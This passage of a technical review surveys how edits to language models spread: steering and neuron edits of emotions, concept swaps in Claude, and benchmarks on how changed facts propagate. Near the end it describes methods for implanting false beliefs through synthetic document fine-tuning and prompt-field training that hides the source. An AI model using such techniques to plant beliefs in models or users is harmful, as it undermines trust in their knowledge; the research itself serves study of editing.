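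This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and Han and colleagues do not discuss it. It would also account for the 0.4 percent overlap between neuron editing and either SAE features or steering, which is well below chance. Attribution scores include the activation as a factor, so they favour active neurons, whereas the ratios favour inactive ones. Replacing the steering vector with a random vector would show how much of the 66 percent remains.

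Their tests of general ability contain another anomaly. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible ending for a short description, unedited Llama-3-8B scored 60.2 percent and every edited version scored between 74.9 and 79.0 percent. Four different emotion edits are unlikely to improve common sense by at least 14.7 points, and Gemma-2-2B showed no such gain. A problem with the unedited score is more likely, perhaps a different scoring rule. On the other four benchmarks, the average fell by 0.6 points with neurons, 0.7 with fine-tuning, 1.0 with steering and 2.6 with SAE features. The results for this model therefore give little support to the claim that edits sometimes improve general ability.

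### Spread to neighbouring emotions

An edit that affects related words may also affect neighbouring concepts that the user wanted to leave alone. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) measured this with short stories and a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After each sentence of a story, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. Steering the model towards sadness also raised the anger ratings and lowered the happiness ratings. Because the happiness ratings fell, the steering vector wasn't simply pushing the model towards higher numbers.

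The unsteered ratings give a map in which emotions lie close together if the model rates stories similarly on them. Steering towards one emotion tended to raise the ratings for nearby emotions too. The correlation between closeness and spread was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for story genres, so closeness accounted for about 42 and 18 percent of the variation in spread. Both correlations may be somewhat too high, because the calculation seems to include each concept's effect on itself. The p-value reported for genres, 0.01, fits 36 pairs, which include each genre paired with itself, better than the 30 pairs of different genres. Closeness on the map did not predict spread for a set of concepts with no common theme.

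Overlapping directions would produce this pattern. Suppose two dimensions of the hidden state stand for pleasantness and arousal, with sadness at (−3, −2), anger at (−3, 2) and happiness at (3, 1). Adding the sadness vector changes each emotion's measurement by its dot product with that vector:

| Emotion | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 9 + 4 | +13 |
| Anger | 9 − 4 | +5 |
| Happiness | −9 − 2 | −11 |

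Anger rises because, like sadness, it is unpleasant, although the two differ in arousal. If the user removed the vector's overlap with anger, sadness would still rise by about 11.

Distances between emotions on the model's map correlated at 0.93 with distances based on how people rate emotion words for pleasantness and arousal. People also see sadness and anger as related, so users may expect some of the spread.

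Difference-of-means vectors affected other emotions less than vectors from linear classifiers did, but their largest effect on the target emotion was also smaller. Bigelow and colleagues applied the classifier vectors at seven layers and the difference-of-means vectors at one, so the comparison is uneven. When they added a classifier vector at only one layer, its effect disappeared within a few layers and the ratings did not change.

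### Does later computation use the edited value?

A steering vector for anger can make many angry words more likely just by directly raising their final scores. The text would then become angrier without the model using the concept of anger in any further computation. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, designed a task that distinguishes this effect from steering that makes the model compute with the concept.

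They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. They used two sets of rules, Q8 and D8, named after the mathematical groups that define them. The rules are known, and they determine a single correct next state for any current state and move.

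The edit changes the hidden bit inside the model without changing the token on the page. If s is the true state and s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit reversed, the edit adds

$$\Delta h = \Pi_U\,\bigl(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\bigr)$$

at the token where the model has written the bit. Here μ(s) is the average hidden state for state s, and Π_U keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. Shih and colleagues then checked whether the model applied the next move to s̃ or to s, using cases where the two give different bits. It followed the edited state in 80 percent of cases under Q8 and 91 percent under D8. Edits of the same rank in other subspaces did so in about 2 percent.

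An edit could get this result by promoting the right answer directly. A move-swap control tests for this by keeping the edited state fixed and changing the next move. Suppose the edit has changed the bit from 0 to 1. A move that keeps the bit should then give 1, and a move that reverses it should give 0. An edit that merely promoted the answer "1" would give 1 after both moves. The model's answer matched the move in the prompt more often than it matched the alternative move, by 57 percentage points under Q8 and 68 under D8.

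Another control copied in a hidden state from a different prompt, where the same state had led to the opposite next bit. Under Q8, the model followed the move in its own prompt in 80 percent of cases and the answer from the other prompt in 20 percent. Both controls gave stronger results in Mistral-7B.

These experiments show that a small edit can change a value that later steps read and update. But these models were trained to write down each state and continue from it. A model without such training may not store anger in a form that later steps use in the same way.

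Shih and colleagues therefore turned to function vectors, which are steering vectors for tasks such as translating a word. To build one, they start with prompts that each show ten examples of the task, and make a second version of each prompt with the answers shuffled among the examples. They find the attention heads whose outputs best restore the right answer when inserted into the shuffled version. The function vector combines the average outputs of those heads at the last token of 45 correct prompts.

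If a function vector works by recreating the model's natural state for the task, two other edits to a shuffled prompt should also work. One copies in the hidden state from the correct prompt at the same layer. The other adds the function vector after shrinking it to the size of the difference between the two prompts' hidden states. The table gives the gain in log-odds for the right answer as a share of the gain from a reference edit. The reference edit copies in the correct prompt's hidden state at that layer and every later one, so it necessarily reproduces the correct prompt's output.

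| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state at every later layer (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| Natural state at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |

Only the full-size vector worked, and it was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama, so it did not work by restoring the natural state at that token and layer. The natural state might still matter in combination with others, because the model still attends to the shuffled examples after the one-layer copy. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model where steering was especially effective, so the results do not show how common such oversized vectors are.

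Other tests gave no sign that the vector quickly creates a lasting task state. Subtracting the vector a few layers after it was added removed its task-specific effect. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unedited models followed the new rule, but part of the vector's effect stayed with the old label. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the right one, while in Llama only the right one worked.

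A difference-of-means vector for anger with a coefficient of 1 is as large as the average natural difference, so reporting the coefficient shows how far an edit departs from that difference. But size alone does not show whether the model uses the emotion. Testing that requires a version of the move-swap test, which applies the same edit to different questions whose right answers differ.

### Swapping concepts in Claude

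*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), includes tests of this kind on ordinary concepts. The tests were run on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not carry over to the small open models used in most editing research.

The method first finds a direction for each word in the vocabulary. It measures how a small change in the hidden state at one layer affects the final hidden state at the current token and later ones, and averages this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. The direction for word w is v_w = Jᵀu_w, where u_w is the word's output vector. Adding v_w to the hidden state at that layer makes the model more likely to produce the word at some point, though not necessarily next.

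To swap concept s for concept t, they write the part of the hidden state that lies along the two directions as c_s v_s + c_t v_t and exchange the two coefficients. This adds

$$\Delta h = (c_s - c_t)\,(v_t - v_s)$$

so the swap has the same form as the other edits, with the gate c_s − c_t and the direction v_t − v_s. If "spider" has a coefficient of 5 and "ant" a coefficient of 1, the gate is 4. Where the two are equal, the edit does nothing.

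To complete one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but swapping the model's internal "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, a swap produced the matching new answer in 70 percent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model computes the answer from the step, and that the swap doesn't work merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

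Another experiment comes closer to the move-swap control by applying the same swap to several questions. When the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were more common when the original concept was only weakly present in the hidden state, as expected, since the gate is then small.

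Most of a concept's representation seems to contribute little to this kind of spread. For the unspoken steps, the researchers averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same concept and subtracted the average over all concepts, much as for a steering vector. They split the result into a part made from up to 25 word directions, which carried 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent. The remainder's rate fell to 6 percent when they stopped the concept from re-entering the word directions at later layers.

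But the swaps did not affect everything connected to a concept. In eight passages, the researchers replaced the internal label for the passage's language with another, such as French for Spanish. When asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. For these passages, the edit changed the model's answers about the language but not the language it wrote in, so success on one would not have reliably predicted success on the other.

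## How far a changed fact spreads to other facts

Many facts follow logically from others, so the consequences of changing a fact are easier to list than those of changing a concept. The table lists some consequences of an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.

| Type of question | Example | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | Where would a tourist go to climb the Eiffel Tower? | Rome |
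| Reversed | Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | The Eiffel Tower |
| Logical consequence | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |
| Two-step, edited fact first | Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
| Two-step, edited fact second | In which city is the main attraction of the 1889 world's fair? | Rome |
| Should stay the same | Whose company built the Eiffel Tower? | Gustave Eiffel's |

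CounterFact tests rewordings and facts about similar subjects. Two other benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, cover most of the remaining types.

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues built the RippleEdits benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains edits to 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. Hand-written rules for 54 relations generate about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The benchmark counts only successful edits and questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, so that missing knowledge does not count as a failure of the edit to spread.

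One edit gives the musician Prince a false sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the six tests for this edit, along with percentage accuracy on edits to popular subjects. The first column of results comes from the original experiments on GPT-2 XL, and the others from *SUIT* (2025), which presents a newer editing method.

| Test | Example | MEMIT, 2023 | MEMIT, 2025 | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
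| Logical consequence | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 6.7 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Two-step, edited fact first | The profession of Prince's sibling is Carminowe's | 45.2 | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Two-step, edited fact second | The founder of Paisley Park Records has Carminowe as a sibling | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | 100 | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
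| Other correct answers kept | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 100 | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Other relations kept | Prince's mother is the same | 24.3 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

In 2023, MEMIT averaged 50 percent across six tests, but only because it scored 100 percent on two of them. It averaged 24 percent on the other four. Changes to facts about popular subjects are especially hard to spread, perhaps because so many other facts depend on those subjects. After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8 percent of the logical consequences right for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones.

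MEMIT's scores differ so much between the two experiments that we can't infer a trend over time from the table. The newer methods did better than MEMIT in the same experiment but still missed about three quarters of the logical consequences. The zeros for all three methods may reflect a problem with the test, since GPT-2 XL edited with ROME or MEMIT answered 38 to 39 percent of such questions correctly when Cohen and colleagues averaged over all three sets of edits.

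In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both wanted and unwanted changes. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, and on average 62.5 percent of the facts that should have changed did. But the model's answers went from right to wrong for 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit had the highest rate of unwanted changes, at 71.2 percent. Its constraint protects a sample of facts from Wikipedia, but that sample may not include facts closely related to the edited one.

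In the original experiments by Cohen and colleagues, stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights. They put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each question. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this scored 82.5 percent on random subjects, compared with 48.7 percent for ROME. One likely reason is that attention can read a fact in the prompt from any later token and at any layer, whereas ROME stores it at one layer under one key.

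### MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require linking two to four facts, or "hops". For example, a model edited to name Rishi Sunak as British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. The benchmark has 9,218 sets of questions about invented changes and 1,868 about real changes between 2021 and 2023.

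In a harder example, the question is which city has the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator. Before any edits, the answer is Emeryville, because the creator is Andrew Stanton and his employer is Pixar, which is based there. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the right answer becomes Beijing.

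The table gives GPT-J's results in percent. A multi-step question counts as correct if the model correctly answers at least one of its three wordings. The unedited model is scored against the original answers, and the edited models are scored against the new ones.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Multi-step questions | Multi-step, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
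| No edit | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

GPT-J often failed to combine facts even before editing, so editing does not fully explain a low score. But the unedited model answered 40.5 percent of questions correctly when it could recall every fact in the chain. If it had combined edited facts just as well, ROME would have scored about 34 percent (0.846 × 40.5) instead of 7.4 percent.

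### Why a question can miss the edit

Rank-one edits mostly fail to change the answers to reversed questions, which do not contain the subject's name. The test question that asks for Nicholas Carminowe's sibling is reversed in this way, which may help explain the low scores on logical consequences. Guo and colleagues add a second key for the reversed fact, but this is in effect a second edit and does not make the first one spread.

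In a two-step question, a model must use one fact to find another. For example, to complete "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is", it must get from the baseball player Mathews to the United States, and from there to Washington. The United States is the bridge between the two facts, and it does not appear in the question. Biran and colleagues (2024) argued in *Hopping Too Late* that a model can identify the bridge in layers too late to use it for looking up the second fact.

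Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, extended this work with unedited models that knew both facts. They looked for the bridge and the answer by decoding hidden states into words at the last token of the first step ("of") and the last token of the question ("is"). The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Each cell shows how often they found the item and, in brackets, the average layer where it first appeared.

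| What they looked for | Model answers correctly | Model fails, but can use this bridge in other questions | Model fails in every question with this bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge at the end of the first step | 63% (6) | 75% (6) | 49% (8) |
| Bridge at the end of the question | 68% (13) | 60% (10) | 18% (21) |
| Answer at the end of the question | 57% (19) | 23% (21) | 18% (18) |

When the model succeeded, the bridge typically appeared at the end of the first step around layer 6 and at the end of the question around layer 13, and the answer followed around layer 19. When the model always failed with a given bridge, the bridge rarely reached the end of the question, and arrived late when it did. The decoding misses a lot, finding the answer in only 57 percent of the cases that the model got right.

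Yao and colleagues then intervened in the failed cases. When the bridge hadn't reached the end of the question, copying it there from the end of the first step usually helped most. When it had reached the end, strengthening it by feeding hidden states back into the model worked better. These interventions are stronger evidence than the decoding alone, because they show that changing the bridge changes the answer.

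These findings suggest why weight edits fail on such questions. Suppose an edit changes the capital of the United States. The question about Mathews does not name the United States, so no token has the key that activates the edit. The bridge typically reaches the last token around layer 13, after the edited layers, since MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model of similar depth.

If the edit instead changes Mathews's citizenship to the United Kingdom, the gate opens at his name. But the added vector was chosen to make the words "United Kingdom" likely, and later layers may not be able to use it to find London. Editing a late layer doesn't solve the problem either. WISE changed the answer to a direct question at about layer 29, which is probably too late for a second lookup.

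Having the model write out its reasoning should help with timing, because once it has written "James Watt", later lookups can use the name. This raised ROME's score on MQuAKE from 7.4 to 19.9 percent, which is still only half the unedited model's score, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

### Training a model to use the new fact

CaKE, the method of Yao and colleagues, trains the model on tasks that require the edited fact at different steps of reasoning. The tasks use temporary, made-up properties to avoid giving away the answers to test questions. One task states that Japan is coloured green, then asks for the capital of the country coloured green. The model must identify the country as Japan before it can give the capital.

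The table gives accuracy on MQuAKE for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent. The LoRA row is for ordinary fine-tuning on the edits.

| Method | Single steps, invented changes | Multi-step, invented changes | Multi-step, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| WISE | 38.2 | 24.0 | 62.9 |
| LoRA | 66.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
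| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 |

Models edited with CaKE answered twice as many multi-step questions about invented changes as those edited with the next best method. Models edited with ROME recalled single facts almost as well but combined them far less often, so CaKE's advantage does not come mainly from recall. The gap between CaKE and LoRA was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, where CaKE scored 65.4 percent and LoRA 53.2 percent on invented changes, and 94.6 and 90.6 percent on real ones.

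The gain from CaKE shows that training a model to reason with a fact improves its reasoning with that fact. It is weaker evidence for the theory about layers and tokens, because CaKE also gives the model more varied text about each fact than a one-sentence edit does.

### Predicting the spread from similarity

An edit should spread most between facts that depend on the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measure this with GradSim. Let P_x be the probability that the model gives to the original answer for fact x, and let ∇P_x be its gradient with respect to the weights. Then

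$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos(\nabla P_x, \nabla P_y)$$

The first-order approximation shows why this could work. If training takes a small step of size η along the gradient for fact x, the probability for fact y changes by

$$\Delta P_y \approx \eta\, \nabla P_x \cdot \nabla P_y = \eta\, \lVert \nabla P_x \rVert\, \lVert \nabla P_y \rVert\, \text{GradSim}(x, y)$$

The change is zero when the gradients are at right angles. ROME and MEMIT do not take gradient steps on all the weights, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

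Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits, using ROME and MEMIT to edit GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B. Among facts that should change, the correlation between GradSim and how successfully the edit spread reached 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the gap between the clusters rather than a steady relationship within each.

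An edit can also wrongly affect other statements if their gradients are similar to those of the edited statement. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The original and negated statements had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" after one also raised it after the other. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models tended to answer "Syria". By contrast, gradients for the same fact in English and Chinese were nearly at right angles in the bilingual model Baichuan, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

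However, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's log-probability for the RippleEdits facts that should stay the same. This may be because they counted rises as positive and falls as negative. If facts with higher GradSim changed more, but some rose and others fell, the correlation could miss it.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured the size of the change, ignoring its direction. Their method, CLaRE, compares two facts by the cosine similarity of their hidden states at the subject's last token in one middle layer. For each model, they tested it on 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an edited fact and another fact. The table gives the range, across five editing methods, of the rank correlations between this similarity and the change in the other fact's log-probability.

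| Model | GradSim | CLaRE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.82 |
| GPT-J | 0.51–0.60 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.80 |

CLaRE predicted the changes better in every case. This makes sense for rank-one edits, because similar hidden states produce similar keys, and an edit made for one key also takes effect for similar keys. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) had already proposed that correlations in this hidden space are the main source of ripple effects.

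The exact figures are less certain. Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to give higher correlations than a random sample would. They also report two values for what appears to be the same correlation. For AlphaEdit on Llama-3, CLaRE's correlation with the shift in the model's whole output is 0.88 in one table and 0.65 in another.

CLaRE also needs only about 16 kilobytes of storage per fact for Llama-3-8B, while GradSim stores a 32-gigabyte gradient for each. Baser and colleagues could therefore compare 11,427 facts with one another. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. In one cluster of similar facts, 88 percent of the links joined facts about different subjects, so protecting only the edited subject's other facts would miss most of the similar facts.

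The evidence from these studies, all of it correlational, suggests that similarity predicts how much an answer will change but not whether it should.

### Editing related facts together

Huang and colleagues found that facts meant to stay the same after an edit changed more often when their keys were close to the edited key. Facts that should change with the edit were most likely to do so when their keys were moderately close, and less likely when the keys were very close but the answers differed.

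The second pattern follows from how a weight matrix works. If two keys are identical, the matrix must give them the same output. If they are 0.1 apart but need outputs that are 10 apart, the matrix must magnify the difference by a factor of 100, which would distort its outputs for many other inputs.

Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), plans the outputs for an edited fact and its consequences together before changing any weights. Let k_i be the key for fact i, v_i its planned output, o_i\* its new answer and W the original matrix. JNO minimises

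$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1 + d_i)\, \lVert v_i - W k_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\, \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

The first term makes the new answers likely. The middle term penalises large changes more heavily where they could affect a protected fact. Its d_i is the highest absolute cosine similarity between k_i and any key that should keep its output. The weight s_ij in the last term is roughly one divided by the squared distance between two keys, so facts with close keys get similar outputs.

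JNO then checks whether the planned outputs produce the new answers. It cancels the edit if they fail to produce the main answer or too many of the others. Otherwise, it changes the weights using AlphaEdit's constraint. On RippleEdits, Huang and colleagues report improvements of at least 7.0 percent both in making the wanted changes and in preserving what should stay the same.

The method uses logical rules to generate the consequences of a changed fact in advance, then edits those facts too, rather than making a single edit spread by itself. It can therefore update only the consequences that the rules produce.

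### Old facts that survive an edit

An edit can make a model give a new answer without removing the old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for the old answers by setting a small share of the edited weights to zero. They trained one pattern of zeros, called a mask, on many edits and tested it on edits to other facts.

In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10 percent of the weights in the edited matrix reversed 82 percent of unseen ROME edits, making the old answer more probable than the new one. Across three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, masks reversed 68 to 82 percent of unseen ROME edits and 70 to 78 percent of unseen MEMIT edits. The masks could not have memorised these facts, so the information about the old answers must have remained in the model.

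Holmov and colleagues trace the effect to attention. The edit writes a strong signal at the edited layer, and attention in later layers focuses more on that signal and less on the old fact. They argue that edits fail to spread because the model has suppressed the old fact without replacing it.

The error analysis by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the survival of the old fact only partly explains why edits fail to spread to related facts. They examined 200 failed RippleEdits questions for each of three models. After ROME edits, the models gave the old answer in only 20 to 27 percent of these failures. In the rest, they either declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer, which a surviving old fact doesn't explain well.

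### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Most of these tests use short questions about facts one or two steps away from the edited fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding standard, belief depth, which covers whether the model uses a new fact in indirectly related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether it represents the fact internally like one it learned in ordinary training.

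They tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible recent events, and others were absurd, such as a law that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** the best of 20 persuasive prompts that state the fact.
- **AlphaEdit:** a series of edits, one for each claim in a longer description of the fact.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF):** training on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that assume the fact is true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

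One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the true temperature is 350°F. To test how far it spread, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers. Unlike AlphaEdit, prompting and SDF both spread the false facts to such tasks, though results were weaker for absurd facts in practical tasks.

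Only SDF held up well under challenge. When Slocum and colleagues told models to ignore what they had been taught and reason from first principles, prompted models often dropped the false fact, while SDF models mostly kept it. SDF models also kept most facts through a four-turn debate with another model. The absurd facts were more fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

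Measurements of the hidden states gave similar results. The model represented most SDF facts much like true ones, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge remained distinguishable. Facts supplied in the prompt also looked different from true ones, which suggests that the model was only following the prompt.

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because its format of subject and object suits "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" better than a description several paragraphs long. Even so, SDF shows that a change to the weights can have far-reaching consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that changes spread less well when the model was trained on paraphrases of the description instead of more varied documents. SDF also requires tens of thousands of documents and a training run for each fact, while a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds.

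Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for each fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, stating each document's fact in a marked field of the prompt. They wanted the model to treat any new fact in that field as something it already knew. They counted an answer as a success if it relied on the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

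The success rate on simple questions about facts absent from training was 9 percent for the original model, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and success was lower on two public datasets.

On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model came close to ordinary SDF for most types of fact, but it gave in more easily when a user pushed back. It kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which models trained on a single false fact lost. SDF can therefore have side effects that a test of related facts would miss.

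Sutradhar and Roger also checked how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when they decoded the middle layers. In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts in the marked field as for true facts. Another round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, but they warn that this optimises the measure they use to judge success, so the scores are harder to trust.

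### When the right consequences are unclear

All these tests assume that we know what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* objects that the edited fact often doesn't determine this. For example, Qin and colleagues expect the Syrian DiCaprio to speak Arabic, but an American actor could become a Syrian citizen and still mainly speak English. In the MQuAKE example, if James Watt had created WALL-E, he might well have worked for Pixar instead of the University of Glasgow.

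Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edit and use written rules to decide which should change. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to decide this automatically for more distant facts. The part of MQuAKE based on real changes mostly avoids this problem, because the correct answers can be checked against the real world. This doesn't work for edits about things that never happened.

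Slocum and colleagues instead write several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true. If gravity follows a different law in that world, they can specify whether the length of the year also changes. This approach works for any edit, but it turns one changed fact into many, and whoever writes the description has to choose the consequences.

The objection does apply to some of the reported failures. When Cohen and colleagues stated the new fact in the prompt, 65 to 71 percent of the failures in GPT-NeoX and LLaMA were answers such as "unknown". The benchmark marks these as wrong, though some may be reasonable when the edit doesn't settle the matter. But other answers are wrong on any interpretation, such as saying both that DiCaprio is a citizen of Syria and that he isn't, or giving "Syria" as the name of a language.

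### Steering vectors and sparse features

The main comparisons on these benchmarks did not test ordinary steering vectors or SAE features, so it is hard to say whether edits made with them spread to related facts better or worse than weight edits do. Cohen and colleagues tested three weight-editing methods and a prompt, while Yao and colleagues tested weight edits and methods that store edits separately.

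Some evidence suggests that changes to activations can spread if they act in the right place. REMEDI's vectors, for example, led GPT-J to infer a person's occupation from an attribute. Yao and colleagues worked with two-step questions and replaced the bridge, or intermediate answer, at the last token. For a question about the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced France with China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. These replacements worked in 85 percent of cases in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

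These replacements solve the timing problem because they put the new bridge entity at the token and layer where the model looks up the second fact. But Yao and colleagues chose the question and the token for each replacement. A lasting edit would need a gate that applies the replacement only when the model reached France from the Eiffel Tower. Without one, a vector that turns France into China would also change the model's answers about the currency used at the Louvre.
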